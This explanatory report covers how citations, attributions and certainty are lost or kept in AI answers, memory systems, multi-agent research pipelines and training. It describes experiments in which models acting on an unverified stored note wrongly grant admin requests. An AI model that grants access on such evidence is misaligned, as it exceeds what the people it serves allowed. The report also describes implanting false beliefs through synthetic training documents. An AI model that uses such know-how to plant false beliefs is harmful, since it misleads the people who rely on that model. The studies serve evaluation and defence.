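To check a product's citations, a tester could start with 300 answers from real use and pick one claim at random from each. Errors tend to cluster within answers, so 300 claims from 30 answers would be much less informative. If about 11% of claims are unsupported, a sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 would bring it below 2. This method gives claims in short answers extra weight, which the tester can correct by weighting each claim by the number of claims in its answer.

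The cited pages should be saved when the product gives the answer, in full. Goo and colleagues warn that showing a judge only the start of each passage can multiply the apparent number of unsupported citations. Two people then label every claim separately and settle their disagreements afterwards. Following the AIS order, they read the answer before the documents, because someone who has already read the warehouse article knows that Armature sells robots. They record:

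1. From the answer alone, who stands behind the claim and whether that source has an interest in it.
2. From the cited page, whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it.
3. Whether the page attributes the claim to somebody, and whether the answer kept that attribution.
4. Whether the answer changed a hedge or widened the claim, since certainty distortion can survive a support check.
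5. Whether another document that the product retrieved disagrees.

The first and third items give grade retention, and the second gives the usual support rate. Reporting them separately reveals lost attributions even when the support rate is good. If the product passes text between several agents, the tester should also save the intermediate versions, because citations can disappear at any step.

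A model judge can extend the audit to more claims once the tester has compared it with the human labels. Two numbers are needed: $c$, the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and $f$, the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. If the judge flags a share $q$ of all claims, the true unsupported rate is approximately

$$p = \frac{q - f}{c - f}$$

If a judge flags 12% of claims, catches 80% of the bad ones ($c$) and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones ($f$), the true rate of bad claims is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. The values of $c$ and $f$ have to be measured on the product's own answers. Using DeBERTa-NLI's published values with its 18% flag rate would give a negative result.

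A sample of 300 claims may contain only about 33 unsupported ones, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 14 points on a catch rate of 80%. The tester can narrow that margin by labelling more of the claims the judge flagged and more of those it passed, then weighting the two groups by their actual shares of all claims. This comparison should exclude any examples used to write the judge's prompt.

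The judge's ability to assess attributions needs a separate test. The tester takes 50 sentences that correctly attribute a claim to an unnamed source or one with a stake in it, copies each without the attribution, and gives the judge both versions in random order. A judge that passes both "Armature says its robots cut picking errors by 40%" and "Robots cut picking errors by 40%" may be fine for measuring support, but people will have to score grade retention.

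## Recording grades when text passes through several steps

Suppose a buyer's AI assistant reads the warehouse article in March and takes notes. It shortens the notes in April to save space, and in June it uses the shortened notes to answer a question about Northfield. By then the article is no longer in the model's input, so if the April version was just "Northfield closing three warehouses", the June answer can't mention the two unnamed people.

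In rough outline, memory systems for AI assistants use a model to extract facts from a conversation or document, merge them with facts already stored, and retrieve the best matches for later questions. Longer inputs cost more to process, so developers tune these systems for brevity and speed as well as for correct answers. Kwon (2026) points out in *FACTWASH* that a note can do well on all three after losing who made the claim and how sure they were. For example, a note without those details can still correctly answer "Which company is closing warehouses?"

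Memory systems can also record plans as events that have already happened. Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026), in *AgentMemGate*, wrote 147 conversations, most of which mention a plan, such as a move to Seattle, that the user later carries out, abandons or leaves open. Two widely used memory systems, mem0 and Graphiti, presented 35.2% and 27.3% of the pending plans as having already happened. Yet mem0 correctly answered 78.9% of the questions at the end, partly because users had often confirmed their plans by then. A test that asks questions only at the end would miss many of these errors.

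Sharma and colleagues keep plans out of the main store until the user confirms or drops them. In their own memory system, this cut the share of unrealised plans stored as fact from 87.5% to zero in one set of conversations. In a harder set, 3.4% to 5.7% were still stored as fact. The same approach could stop an assistant from recording Northfield's warehouses as already closed.

### How often hearsay becomes fact

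Kwon also found that of 29 bad notes made from business emails, only two (7%) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on the claim. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. Of 20 bad notes made from conversations containing hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost such a qualifier.

These are shares of the bad notes, although Kwon's later paper *Explicit, Not Longer* describes them as shares of all notes. The conversations were constructed to contain hearsay, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary conversations. Kwon labelled the email notes alone, then relabelled 40 of them and gave the same label 70% of the time. The difference between the two settings is large enough that some labelling errors wouldn't eliminate it, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

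FACTWASH itself is a program that compares each new note with its source. Mostly it uses lists of words, so it can flag a note if the source sentence has "rumor has it" and the note has nothing similar. On text that other researchers had labelled, the lists did much better on negation than on attribution:

| What the word list looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 89% | 94% |
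| Hedges | 89% | 66% |
| Attributions | 91% | 49% |

English has fairly few words for negation, but it has too many ways to attribute a claim to someone else to list them all. Kwon added forty phrases to catch a set of unusual hedges and attributions, and recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%. Recall was 14% on a second set written afterwards.

Kwon then ran the program on mem0 with ten pieces of hedged hearsay. The memory system stored eight notes, and the program flagged five. Mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a note that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", omitting that this was a rumour and inventing a date. With only eight notes, the true rate of flagged notes could be anywhere from about 31% to 86%. The program also wrongly flagged one of five notes from confident sources.

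Asking a model whether a note would mislead a later reader isn't clearly better than using word lists. On 20 misleading notes from real use, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10 and the word lists caught 19. On deliberately unusual wording, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 92% and the word lists caught 58%. The models often passed a bad note because it kept the "core fact", the same mistake a lenient citation check makes.

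Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found a similar problem in a larger sample of 400 notes made from two public collections of long conversations. They could not find adequate support in the earlier conversation for about a fifth of the notes. One note described a woman as actively building a sports academy, when in the conversation she only "aspires" to set one up. Three models used as checkers let through 59% to 90% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method.

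The notes also changed as the system rewrote them, as radiology reports did under repeated paraphrase. With Google's Gemma model, the share of notes in which an event's status (planned, uncertain or real) had changed rose from 15.8% of the first notes to 78.1% by the fourth round. The set of notes differed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

### Labelled fields and asides

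If a system controls how it writes its notes, it can record the source and certainty in a form that is harder to lose. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon compared two ways of doing this, using 60 invented claims on subjects from medicine to scheduling. In the style of that test, the leak about Northfield would look like this:

- **Labelled fields:** Northfield will close three warehouses / SOURCE: two people familiar with its plans / CERTAINTY: unverified
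- **An aside:** Northfield will close three warehouses (per two people familiar with its plans; unverified)

A model received one version of the claim along with seven unrelated notes and had to compress all eight into either 25 or 12 words. A second model call saw only the result and judged whether the claim was now a plain fact, qualified or missing. The table shows how often it was still qualified.

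| Model and claims | Fields | Aside | Claims where fields did better | Claims where the aside did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, original 60 | 30% | 14% | 37 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original 60 | 56% | 41% | 30 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 29% | 13% | 38 | 1 |

The last row is a replication. Kwon published the new claims, a prediction and a rule for success before running it. That makes it unlikely that the first result came from choosing claims that happened to work, although Kwon wrote both sets.

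Even with fields, Haiku lost the qualification or the whole claim about 70% of the time. The word limits were severe, and under looser limits fields helped only a little. The measure is also more lenient than checking whether the grade was kept, because a claim counted as qualified if it kept any sign of doubt. "Northfield may close three warehouses" would pass even though it omits the source.

Kwon also tried versions between the two forms. Adding labels improved results by 10 points on Haiku and 13 on Sonnet, while padding the aside with irrelevant words gave no reliable benefit on either. Full sentences, such as "This came from two people familiar with its plans", did about as well as fields, though the test was too small to show that they are equally good. Fields have the practical advantage that a simple program can check whether one is empty, although it can't easily tell whether one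 has been filled in wrongly.

The paper lists nine claims that Kwon withdrew, three of which had been its title claim. An early test with ten claims, all about office work, suggested that fields didn't help Sonnet at all. A scoring bug excluded some of the clearest cases and inflated the average advantage from 4.0 points to 9.3. In one draft, Kwon concluded that grammar explained the effect, but tests on a second model then gave a different breakdown. The main result has survived a good deal of checking, but it comes from one author and two models by the same company.

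Fields did worst when sources disagreed. Across the seven test claims of this kind, they had essentially no advantage on Sonnet. One claim was that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, and its source field read "sales said Helsinki, the account plan says Berlin". Putting both sources in one field recreates the kind of aside the format was meant to avoid. An obvious fix is to store a separate record for each source, so that Armature's 40% and an independent test's 12% each have their own, but Kwon hasn't tested a format with room for more than one source.

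### The Northfield leak as a stored record

In Kwon's full four-field format, claim 2 could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| CLAIM | Northfield will close three warehouses |
| SOURCE | Two unnamed people familiar with its plans, quoted in a news article; Northfield declined to comment |
| CERTAINTY | Unverified |
| AS_OF | The article's publication date |

The certainty field can be asserted, hedged, rumor or unverified. "Asserted" would also be defensible here because the two people state the claim flatly, but a later reader might think it means the claim is well established. The field combines how firmly the source commits to a claim with how well the claim is supported, which the five fields described earlier record separately.

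The format also has no field for a source's interest in a claim, so the source field for claim 3 should contain "Armature, which sells the robots". The company's name alone would mean little by June. For the $30 billion market, the source field should contain "none given". If it were blank, nobody could tell whether the article gave no source or the system had lost it.

The date matters because the closures are a plan, which may change. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also storing each item's update history, any conflicts and any event that made it invalid. If Northfield announced in May that it would close only two warehouses, the system could mark the March record as out of date instead of retrieving both records as equally current.

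### Later steps that ignore the label

A qualifier kept in the record is useful only if the next step uses it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, put five models in charge of access to a computer system. Each had a stored note that a user called Alice was an administrator, although she had view-only access. The table shows how often the models wrongly granted her requests.

| Wording of the note | Requests wrongly granted |
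|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| The same, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% |
| Alice is *probably* an admin | 0–40% |
| *Rumor has it* Alice is an admin | 0–40% |
| *Recorded but never verified* | 0–1% |

The mix of requests caps the score at 81%. Any model that treated the note as certain would reach that score, so identical scores don't show that the models reasoned the same way.

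Attributing the note to a user made no difference on three models, made almost none on GPT-4o-mini, and reduced wrong grants only on Haiku. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models prefer claims with a named source, but those models were choosing between two rival claims. Here no other claim competed with the note, as with the fan fiction that models repeated when they had no better source.

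The word "reportedly" barely helped. Four models granted 81% of requests when the note described Alice as "reportedly" an admin, and Llama 3.1 70B granted 68%. In 18 of 19 such grants sampled from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model mentioned the weak evidence and granted the request anyway. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the note used hearsay wording, so this weakness may be shrinking.

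Kwon concludes that models follow confident wording and disregard the source. That fits most of the table, but the results for warnings are less consistent. In the table, "Recorded but never verified" worked almost perfectly. In another version of the access test, a similar label beside a confident record cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% on Sonnet but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. Small differences in wording or placement evidently matter a lot.

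A stronger instruction not to trust the note reduced wrong grants to zero, but the models then passed every request to a human, even when the note was correct. Two other remedies were more useful:

- **Keeping the doubt in the sentence.** Kwon told the model that wrote the notes to preserve the speaker's hedges. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the decision-making model still acted on statements that had been confident originally.
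- **Checking a second source.** When three models could also look Alice up in an official directory, none wrongly granted a request. The directory was always right in this test, which real ones aren't.

The field experiment measured whether a label survives compression, not whether a later step acts on it. "CERTAINTY: unverified" beside a claim worded as fact resembles the labels that some models ignored, so a later step may ignore it too. Until someone tests both together, it is safer to store the fields and also write the doubt into the claim, as in "Two unnamed people say Northfield will close three warehouses, which nobody has confirmed". An assistant about to cancel a contract because of the closures should first look for an announcement from Northfield.

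When several agents (models that work through a task in steps, often using tools) share a memory, one agent can read a stored claim, reword it and store it again, so that a single source looks like two. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding which claims to store in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. A rule that admitted claims only from authoritative types of source led to false answers in 6% to 9% of cases, against 22% to 47% for the other rules that still let the system answer questions. But the rule relied on the source type being recorded correctly. It would admit Armature's account of the trial if an agent stored it with "university" as the source type.

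### Citations lost between agents

"Deep research" systems answer a question by having several agents search the web, take notes and write a long report with citations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source ones: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared sentences that each agent wrote with the material it had received, and looked for four kinds of error:

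- nothing in the input fully supports the sentence
- the sentence relies on input that had no citation
- the input had a citation, but the sentence has none
- the sentence has citations, but they don't cover everything it relies on

In AI-Q, copying passages from a single page was by far the safest step.

| Step in AI-Q | Output with an error |
|---|---|
| Copying passages from one page | 3.8% |
| Summarising several search results | 62.0% |
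| Writing research notes | 70.8% |
| Writing the final report | 30.9% |

The researchers traced each unsupported claim in the final reports back to an agent. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors started with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were problems with citations. In MS-Agent, some citations in the final report pointed to the system's own notes, which a reader can't use to check anything.

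The 84.7% probably makes the earlier agents look better than they were, because the tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent found to have made an error. If the research notes contained an invented figure and the orchestrator then dropped the figure's citation, the tracing would record only the orchestrator's error. A model made these judgments too, and it matched the final human label on 76% of 50 test sentences.

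Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator copied passages instead of the research notes. In the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 64.5% to 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gain is promising but uncertain.

Copied passages have another advantage for grading, because they can keep the article's own "according to", which a citation alone doesn't.

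A memory system can keep the original wording too. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that links every stored claim to the exact passage that supports it. The system scored 48.3 on a test about long conversations, against 40.7 for the next best system, and 32.3 against 20.6 on questions about contradictions. The test scores answers rather than grades, but a system with the original passage can at least look up who made a claim.

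*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) proposes passing along a signal of doubt taken from an agent's internal state, which could warn the next agent that an earlier one had low confidence. This signal wouldn't replace the source field, because a model's confidence isn't a grade of the evidence.

### Whether a tool's answer is evidence

Agents often treat whatever a tool returns as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that this gives weak claims more credibility than their evidence supports. Suppose one model guesses that Northfield will close its warehouses, then calls a "logistics expert" tool that is another language model. If the second model agrees without consulting any new information, the system has no more evidence than before.

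The paper divides tools into three classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the world. A computation, such as sorting, transforms existing observations by fixed rules. A generator, such as a language model, produces claims, and in this scheme its output should never count as an observation. The paper also presents a theorem that circular support is unavoidable if a system treats all tool results as observations and lets generated claims affect how far it trusts other claims. The theorem follows almost directly from those assumptions, and the paper has no experiments, so the theorem's importance depends on how many real systems meet them.

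Passing a claim through a tool adds no support by itself, and the access test shows how easily a model accepts a stored note as fact. But classifying the tool is a poor way to grade the claim. A memory store is a database, so grading by tool type would count a query to it as an observation, even if the note it returned, "Alice is an admin", was something a model had made up from a rumour. The query shows only that the store contains the note.

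The rule can also be too harsh. If a model accurately summarises the statistics office's report, the summary comes from a generator, but an official count still supports the 8% fall in injuries.

Romanchuk and Bondar go further and argue that using one language model to judge another is unsound however good the judge is. Their conclusion doesn't follow if people have measured how often the judge is right on similar material, because those measurements are evidence from outside both models. Without them, the judge's approval is only the output of another model.

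A system can avoid both problems by recording the original source of each claim separately from the tools that handled it. If a search tool finds Armature's 40% figure, one model summarises it and another approves the summary, the source is still Armature. The recorded source should change only if one of the steps finds new evidence, such as the university's own report of the trial.

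## Training on text labelled by source and reliability

Many models in the access test ignored a note's source, but developers can train a model to use it. They attach a source or a reliability level to each passage, then fine-tune the model on answers that take those labels into account.

### Credibility-aware generation

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, gave the first full account of this method, which they call credibility-aware generation. It has three steps:

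1. **Labelling.** Software divides the retrieved text into whole documents and single sentences. A search program scores how well each piece matches the question, and the scores become three labels: high, medium or low credibility.
2. **Explaining.** GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and writes an explanation of the answer that refers to the labels.
3. **Fine-tuning.** A smaller model trains on about 15,000 examples. Each one pairs a question and its labelled text with the explanation.

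GPT-3.5 gets the answer in advance because it couldn't use the labels reliably by itself. In a warehouse version, an independent test that found 12% might be labelled "high" and Armature's 40% "low". The explanation would be that the high-credibility text gives 12%, so the answer is 12%.

For testing, Pan and colleagues combined three things, each on a scale of 1 to 3 or converted to one. $R$ is how relevant a document is, $S$ is how reliable its source is, and $T$ is its age, which lowers the relevance by one level for every period $t$ that has passed:

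$$\text{credibility} = \min\left(\max\left(R - \lfloor T/t \rfloor,\ 1\right),\ S\right)$$

A highly relevant article ($R = 3$) from a reliable source ($S = 3$) drops to a score of 2 once it is older than $t$. A fake article ($S = 1$) scores 1 no matter how relevant it is.

The table shows the share of questions a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered correctly on three of the seven test sets. In the news quiz, three of every four articles were fakes written by language models, and random guessing would score 25%.

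| Set-up | Multi-step questions | Recent events | News quiz with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 27.0% | 59.8% | 20.4% |
| Documents with labels | 26.8% | 67.9% | 31.5% |
| Labels, and a prompt to reason about them | 31.4% | 75.2% | 39.4% |
| Labels, after training | 54.0% | 83.5% | 61.3% |

On the news quiz, nearly half of the gain came without training. Training produced most of the gain on the multi-step questions, but the training data included similar questions, so some of that gain may come from practice. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the same questions without labels, and it did much worse than the full method on the multi-step questions (33.4% against 57.8%). That model's training data also lacked explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

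The training labels measured only relevance, yet the trained models also did well when a low label meant that an article was fake. They had apparently learned to prefer text with high labels, whatever the labels measured. This makes the method flexible and the choice of label critical. If a user asks how big the warehouse robotics market is, the sentence with the $30 billion figure matches the question best, so labelling by relevance would mark the worst-supported claim in the article as highly credible.

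Some newer models respond to stated reliability without this training. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a test in which a source suggested wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Gemma followed the suggestion 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% accurate, and 58.6% of the time when the prompt described it as 90% accurate. The rates for a Claude model were 2.6% and 20.3%, while Qwen3-32B followed the suggestion about equally often in both cases.

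A model can respond to a source's stated accuracy without using it correctly. On questions with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, and an answer from a source that is never right can be ruled out. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models shifted towards a source's answer even when the prompt said the source was right 0% of the time, and they shifted more when the stated figure was 1% than when it was 5%.

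### Labels from agreement between documents

Labelling by hand is slow, so Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility from how closely documents agree. A program called an embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. CrEst then imagines a perfectly true document and estimates how far each real one is from it. If documents make their errors independently, three of them are enough. With $d_{ij}$ as the average squared distance between documents $i$ and $j$, document $i$'s distance from the truth is

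$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{ij} + d_{ik} - d_{jk}\right)$$

and its credibility score is $1/e_i$.

This method can go wrong because it assumes independence. Suppose two websites reword Armature's press release and a third page reports an independent test. The distance between the two rewordings is 2, and each is 10 from the test. Each rewording then has an $e$ of ½(2 + 10 − 10) = 1, while the test has ½(10 + 10 − 2) = 9. Each rewording therefore gets nine times the credibility of the test, because the press release appeared twice. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, though they argue that this is rare in practice. It may be more common for product claims, which companies pay to spread.

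CrEst can put its labels in the prompt or use them to change the model's attention. With labels in the prompt, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.3% on a set of real search questions and from 43.0% to 50.0% on a harder set. Gemma 7B's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 73.8% on the first set but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on the second.

### Changing attention instead of text

As a model processes each token, its attention heads, which work in parallel, each give every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the result. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the weights on each document's tokens by a credibility score between 0 and 1, then rescales all the weights so they still add up to 1. This does not require training the model.

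Changing every attention head hurts performance, so CrAM changes only the heads where reducing attention to a false document most lowers the probability of the false answer. It finds them by testing one head at a time on 100 questions whose documents include a false one.

The table shows how often Llama 2 13B correctly answered a set of trivia questions when given four good documents and one false one. The researchers, who knew which document was false, assigned the "ideal" scores.

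| Method | Ideal scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Scores in the prompt | 23.1% | 20.5% |
| Documents with low scores removed | Not tested | 54.4% |
| CrAM | 59.9% | 56.2% |

Without the false document, the model got 62.5%, so CrAM undid most of the damage. With ideal scores, it also beat the 13-billion-parameter model from Pan and colleagues. But with GPT-3.5's scores, simply deleting the suspect documents worked almost as well. One reason may be how CrAM converts scores to weights:

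$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The lowest-scoring document always gets a weight of zero, even if it scores only slightly below the others. Scores of 9, 8 and 7 become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the selected heads give no attention to the third document.

CrEst and CrAM both give each document a single score, which doesn't work for the warehouse article. If a search returned the article with a score of 5, the statistics office's bulletin with a 10, and an Armature press release with a 1, CrAM would multiply attention to everything in the article by 0.44. The official injury count and the unsourced market figure would be reduced by the same factor. If the article scored 9 instead, attention to both would increase.

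Scoring each sentence separately, as Pan and colleagues do with their sentence labels, would help, though some sentences make little sense without their neighbours. Adjusting attention also doesn't teach a model how to word a claim. Reducing attention to Armature's sentence makes the model less likely to mention the 40%, but no more likely to write "Armature says" when it does.

### Tying knowledge to its source

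So far the model has had the labelled text in its input. A model answering from memory can use only what it learned in training, so it would need to have learned the text's source as well as its content.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model to name the training document behind an answer. They generated 100,000 short documents of facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then trained it to answer questions about half of them and give the source document's identifier with each answer, and tested it on questions about the other half.

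When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite documents outside the practice half. When it followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers. Khalifa and colleagues think the model associates a single identifier with the whole document, while each question is about one fact. Documents with more facts were also harder to cite.

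Repeating the identifiers added about 80% to the amount of training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative that needed less computation kept one identifier at the end of each document and taught the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it. These experiments used simple artificial facts, so real articles might be harder. But a developer who wants a model to remember that the 40% was a seller's figure should probably put the label beside that claim instead of at the top of the article.

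Other researchers have added web addresses to the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, mainly to make it more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's site name before its text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Their model matched an ordinary one that had trained on 50% more text.

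The addresses also let users steer the model. Its accuracy on common-sense questions was 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan. Scrambled addresses sped up training as much as real ones did, which led Gao and colleagues to conclude that the addresses mainly group similar documents together. A model can imitate the sort of text found on a trivia site without having learned whether the site is reliable, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the model learned which sites to trust.

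Quality labels can also speed up training if they are fine-grained enough. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reported that only web addresses sped up training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then tested more precise quality scores. Training with these scores matched the performance of ordinary training with 40% less text, as training with web addresses did. Rounding the scores to whole numbers removed the benefit, because it left only three values, which gave the model very little information. The scores measured how educational a page was, so a clearly written sales brochure might score well.

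Pan and colleagues found the reverse for labels in a prompt, where a scale from 0 to 9 gave worse results than three levels in 12 of 16 comparisons. They tested this only on models they had not trained, which may have been unable to interpret a score such as 6.

Models can also come to depend on labels at the top of the text. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. Users rarely include a label with their question, so a model that depends on labels could do badly when it has to recognise the source itself.

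### Documents marked as false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warning at the top of a document stops a model from believing what follows. For each of a set of false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true. The claims ranged from believable ones, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league, to absurd ones, such as a different law of gravity. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models "believe something false".

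The notice reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. A longer notice that identified the false parts did no better. When the researchers showed a model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified the notice and classified the documents as false. So a model can use a warning to identify a document as false when asked about it, yet still absorb the document's content in training despite the same warning.

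This may be because a model predicts the next word of a false document better if it learns the false claim, regardless of the notice. The one version that fully prevented belief used conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. The model repeated the claims when given that instruction, but not without it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role, but not its ordinary answers.

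They also edited the documents to cite either famous people and institutions, invented ones, or no sources. This made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Merely including sources in training text therefore doesn't seem to teach a model to use them when judging claims.

A model can learn to take a text's source into account if the source helps it predict something else. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases. A typical training line was a random tag, then "xyz", then "Cleopatra", meaning that xyz was Cleopatra. Questions and answers elsewhere in the training data agreed with the definitions that had one tag and contradicted those that had another.

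The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags and no questions. The model learned more from definitions with the tag that had been reliable, although nothing in the new data showed which tag to trust. The effect was small, and it shrank when the reliable tag was sometimes wrong. On one test, the model learned more from definitions with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The tag differs from the ignored warnings in that paying attention to it improved the model's predictions, while paying attention to the warnings would have made them worse.

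### Pairs of articles that differ in one word

A training set for grading claims within a document should therefore make the right output depend on the source. Part of the set could be real articles in which people have filled in the five fields for every claim. The model would practise producing the fields and writing summaries that keep them.

Real articles have a weakness, though. Government offices tend to report injuries and companies tend to report how good their products are, so a model could guess many grades from the topic. The other part of the set would remove that shortcut with pairs of articles that are identical except for one attribution. Here is a pair made from claim 3:

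> Armature, which sells robots, says they cut picking errors by 40%.

> Armature, which tests robots, says they cut picking errors by 40%.

| | "sells robots" | "tests robots" |
|---|---|---|
| Source type | Company | Company |
| Interest | Yes | None apparent |
| Directness | Its own product, method not given | Apparently its own tests, method not given |
| Commitment | Flat | Flat |
| Independent backing | None | None |
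| Single level | Moderate | High |
| Summary to learn from | Armature says the robots it sells cut picking errors by 40%. | Armature, a robot-testing company, says robots cut picking errors by 40%. |

The name, number and topic are the same, so only the verb can explain the difference in grade. "High" is generous for a test with no stated method, which is a reason to train on the fields as well as the level. Both articles should leave out claim 5. A testing company would also like people to think that a university had confirmed its figure, and graders could disagree about that.

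A pair should count as correct only if the model grades both versions correctly. A model that always answered "moderate" would be right about half of the individual articles and none of the pairs.

If the company with something to sell is the weaker source in every pair, a model may learn to distrust companies in general. Some pairs should therefore make the company the better source. For example, a pair made from claim 2 could attribute the closures to the two unnamed people in one version and to an announcement by Northfield in the other. Other pairs should contain a change that doesn't affect the grade, such as a new name for Armature or 12% in place of 40%, so that the model doesn't learn to change its answer whenever the text changes.

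The edits should also vary in position. In the example, the important word is right next to the claim, so a model could learn to look only there. Some pairs should introduce Armature as a robot seller in the opening paragraph and give the 40% figure near the end, because models did badly at finding a source's connection to a story when the two details were this far apart.

The test data needs companies and publications that don't appear in the training data. *TRACE* (2025), a system that scores the reliability of articles, used 80% of its sources for training and kept the rest for validation and testing, so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising outlets. Both halves of a pair should also be in the same set.

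The results above don't guarantee that this proposed design would work. The most likely failure is that a model learns to grade the edited pairs well but ignores sources in ordinary summaries, so the final test should use real articles and a plain request for a summary.

### Who assigns the labels

Better labels can matter as much as better training. When Pan and colleagues replaced the search program's labels with correct ones, their 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 14.4 percentage points on three test sets. That gain overstates what perfect reliability labels would do, because the "correct" labels gave a high rating to the text that contained the supporting evidence, which practically points to the answer.

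Random errors make labels less useful to the model, as with the tag that was sometimes unreliable. Consistent errors are worse, because the model can learn them as rules. A labeller who always marks official bodies as having no interest would teach the model to trust even ministers who praise their own policies. More examples from the same labeller would strengthen this rule.

People should therefore label the real articles, at least for the interest field, which requires some knowledge of who gains from what. A model could suggest labels for them to correct, and fine-tuned taggers like those from *FactAppeal* could mark the source types. Before training, two people should label a sample separately so that the developer can see which fields they disagree on and avoid teaching the model either person's habits.

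The pairs need less judgment because whoever edits the article knows what changed. Two graders might disagree about whether to rate a seller's figure "moderate" or "low", but both would rate it below the same figure from a company that only tests robots. A developer could train on that comparison alone, without deciding the exact levels.

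## Using rewards to train citation and expressed certainty

Fine-tuning on labelled articles needs somebody to write the right output, such as a summary that keeps "Armature says", whereas reinforcement learning needs only a program that can score outputs. The model writes several answers to the same question, the program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored higher. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If four summaries score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the 0.9 summary and away from the 0.5 one. Over many rounds the model gets better at whatever the program measures, which may not be what the developer wanted.

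### Rewards for citations

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on cited answers from ChatGPT. They then rewarded it for including the facts a good answer should have, and for citation recall and precision. The reward was +0.2 for each success and −0.2 for each failure. They applied each score at the relevant point in the text, with the score for a sentence's support at the end of that sentence and the score for a citation at its closing bracket.

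The placement mattered. The table shows results on a set of long "why" and "how" questions. The two trained versions also used rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-scoring outputs.

| Model | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before the rewards | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| One total score per answer | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Separate scores for each part | 60.9% | 60.2% |
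| ChatGPT | 50.9% | 47.6% |

The reward relied on a small program that judged whether each cited passage implied the sentence citing it. If the program were strictly logical, it would reject claims that had lost their attributions, so the reward might teach a model to keep phrases like "Armature says". With a more lenient program, the reward would teach the model nothing about attribution. In 30 answers from the best version of the model, 63% of the citation errors came from misreading the cited passages, and most of the rest were irrelevant citations.

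Later work improved results on the same benchmark without using rewards. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model's usual representation of a citation marker such as "[2]" with an average of the tokens in document 2. It beat the previous best system by an average of 5.8% on citation quality.

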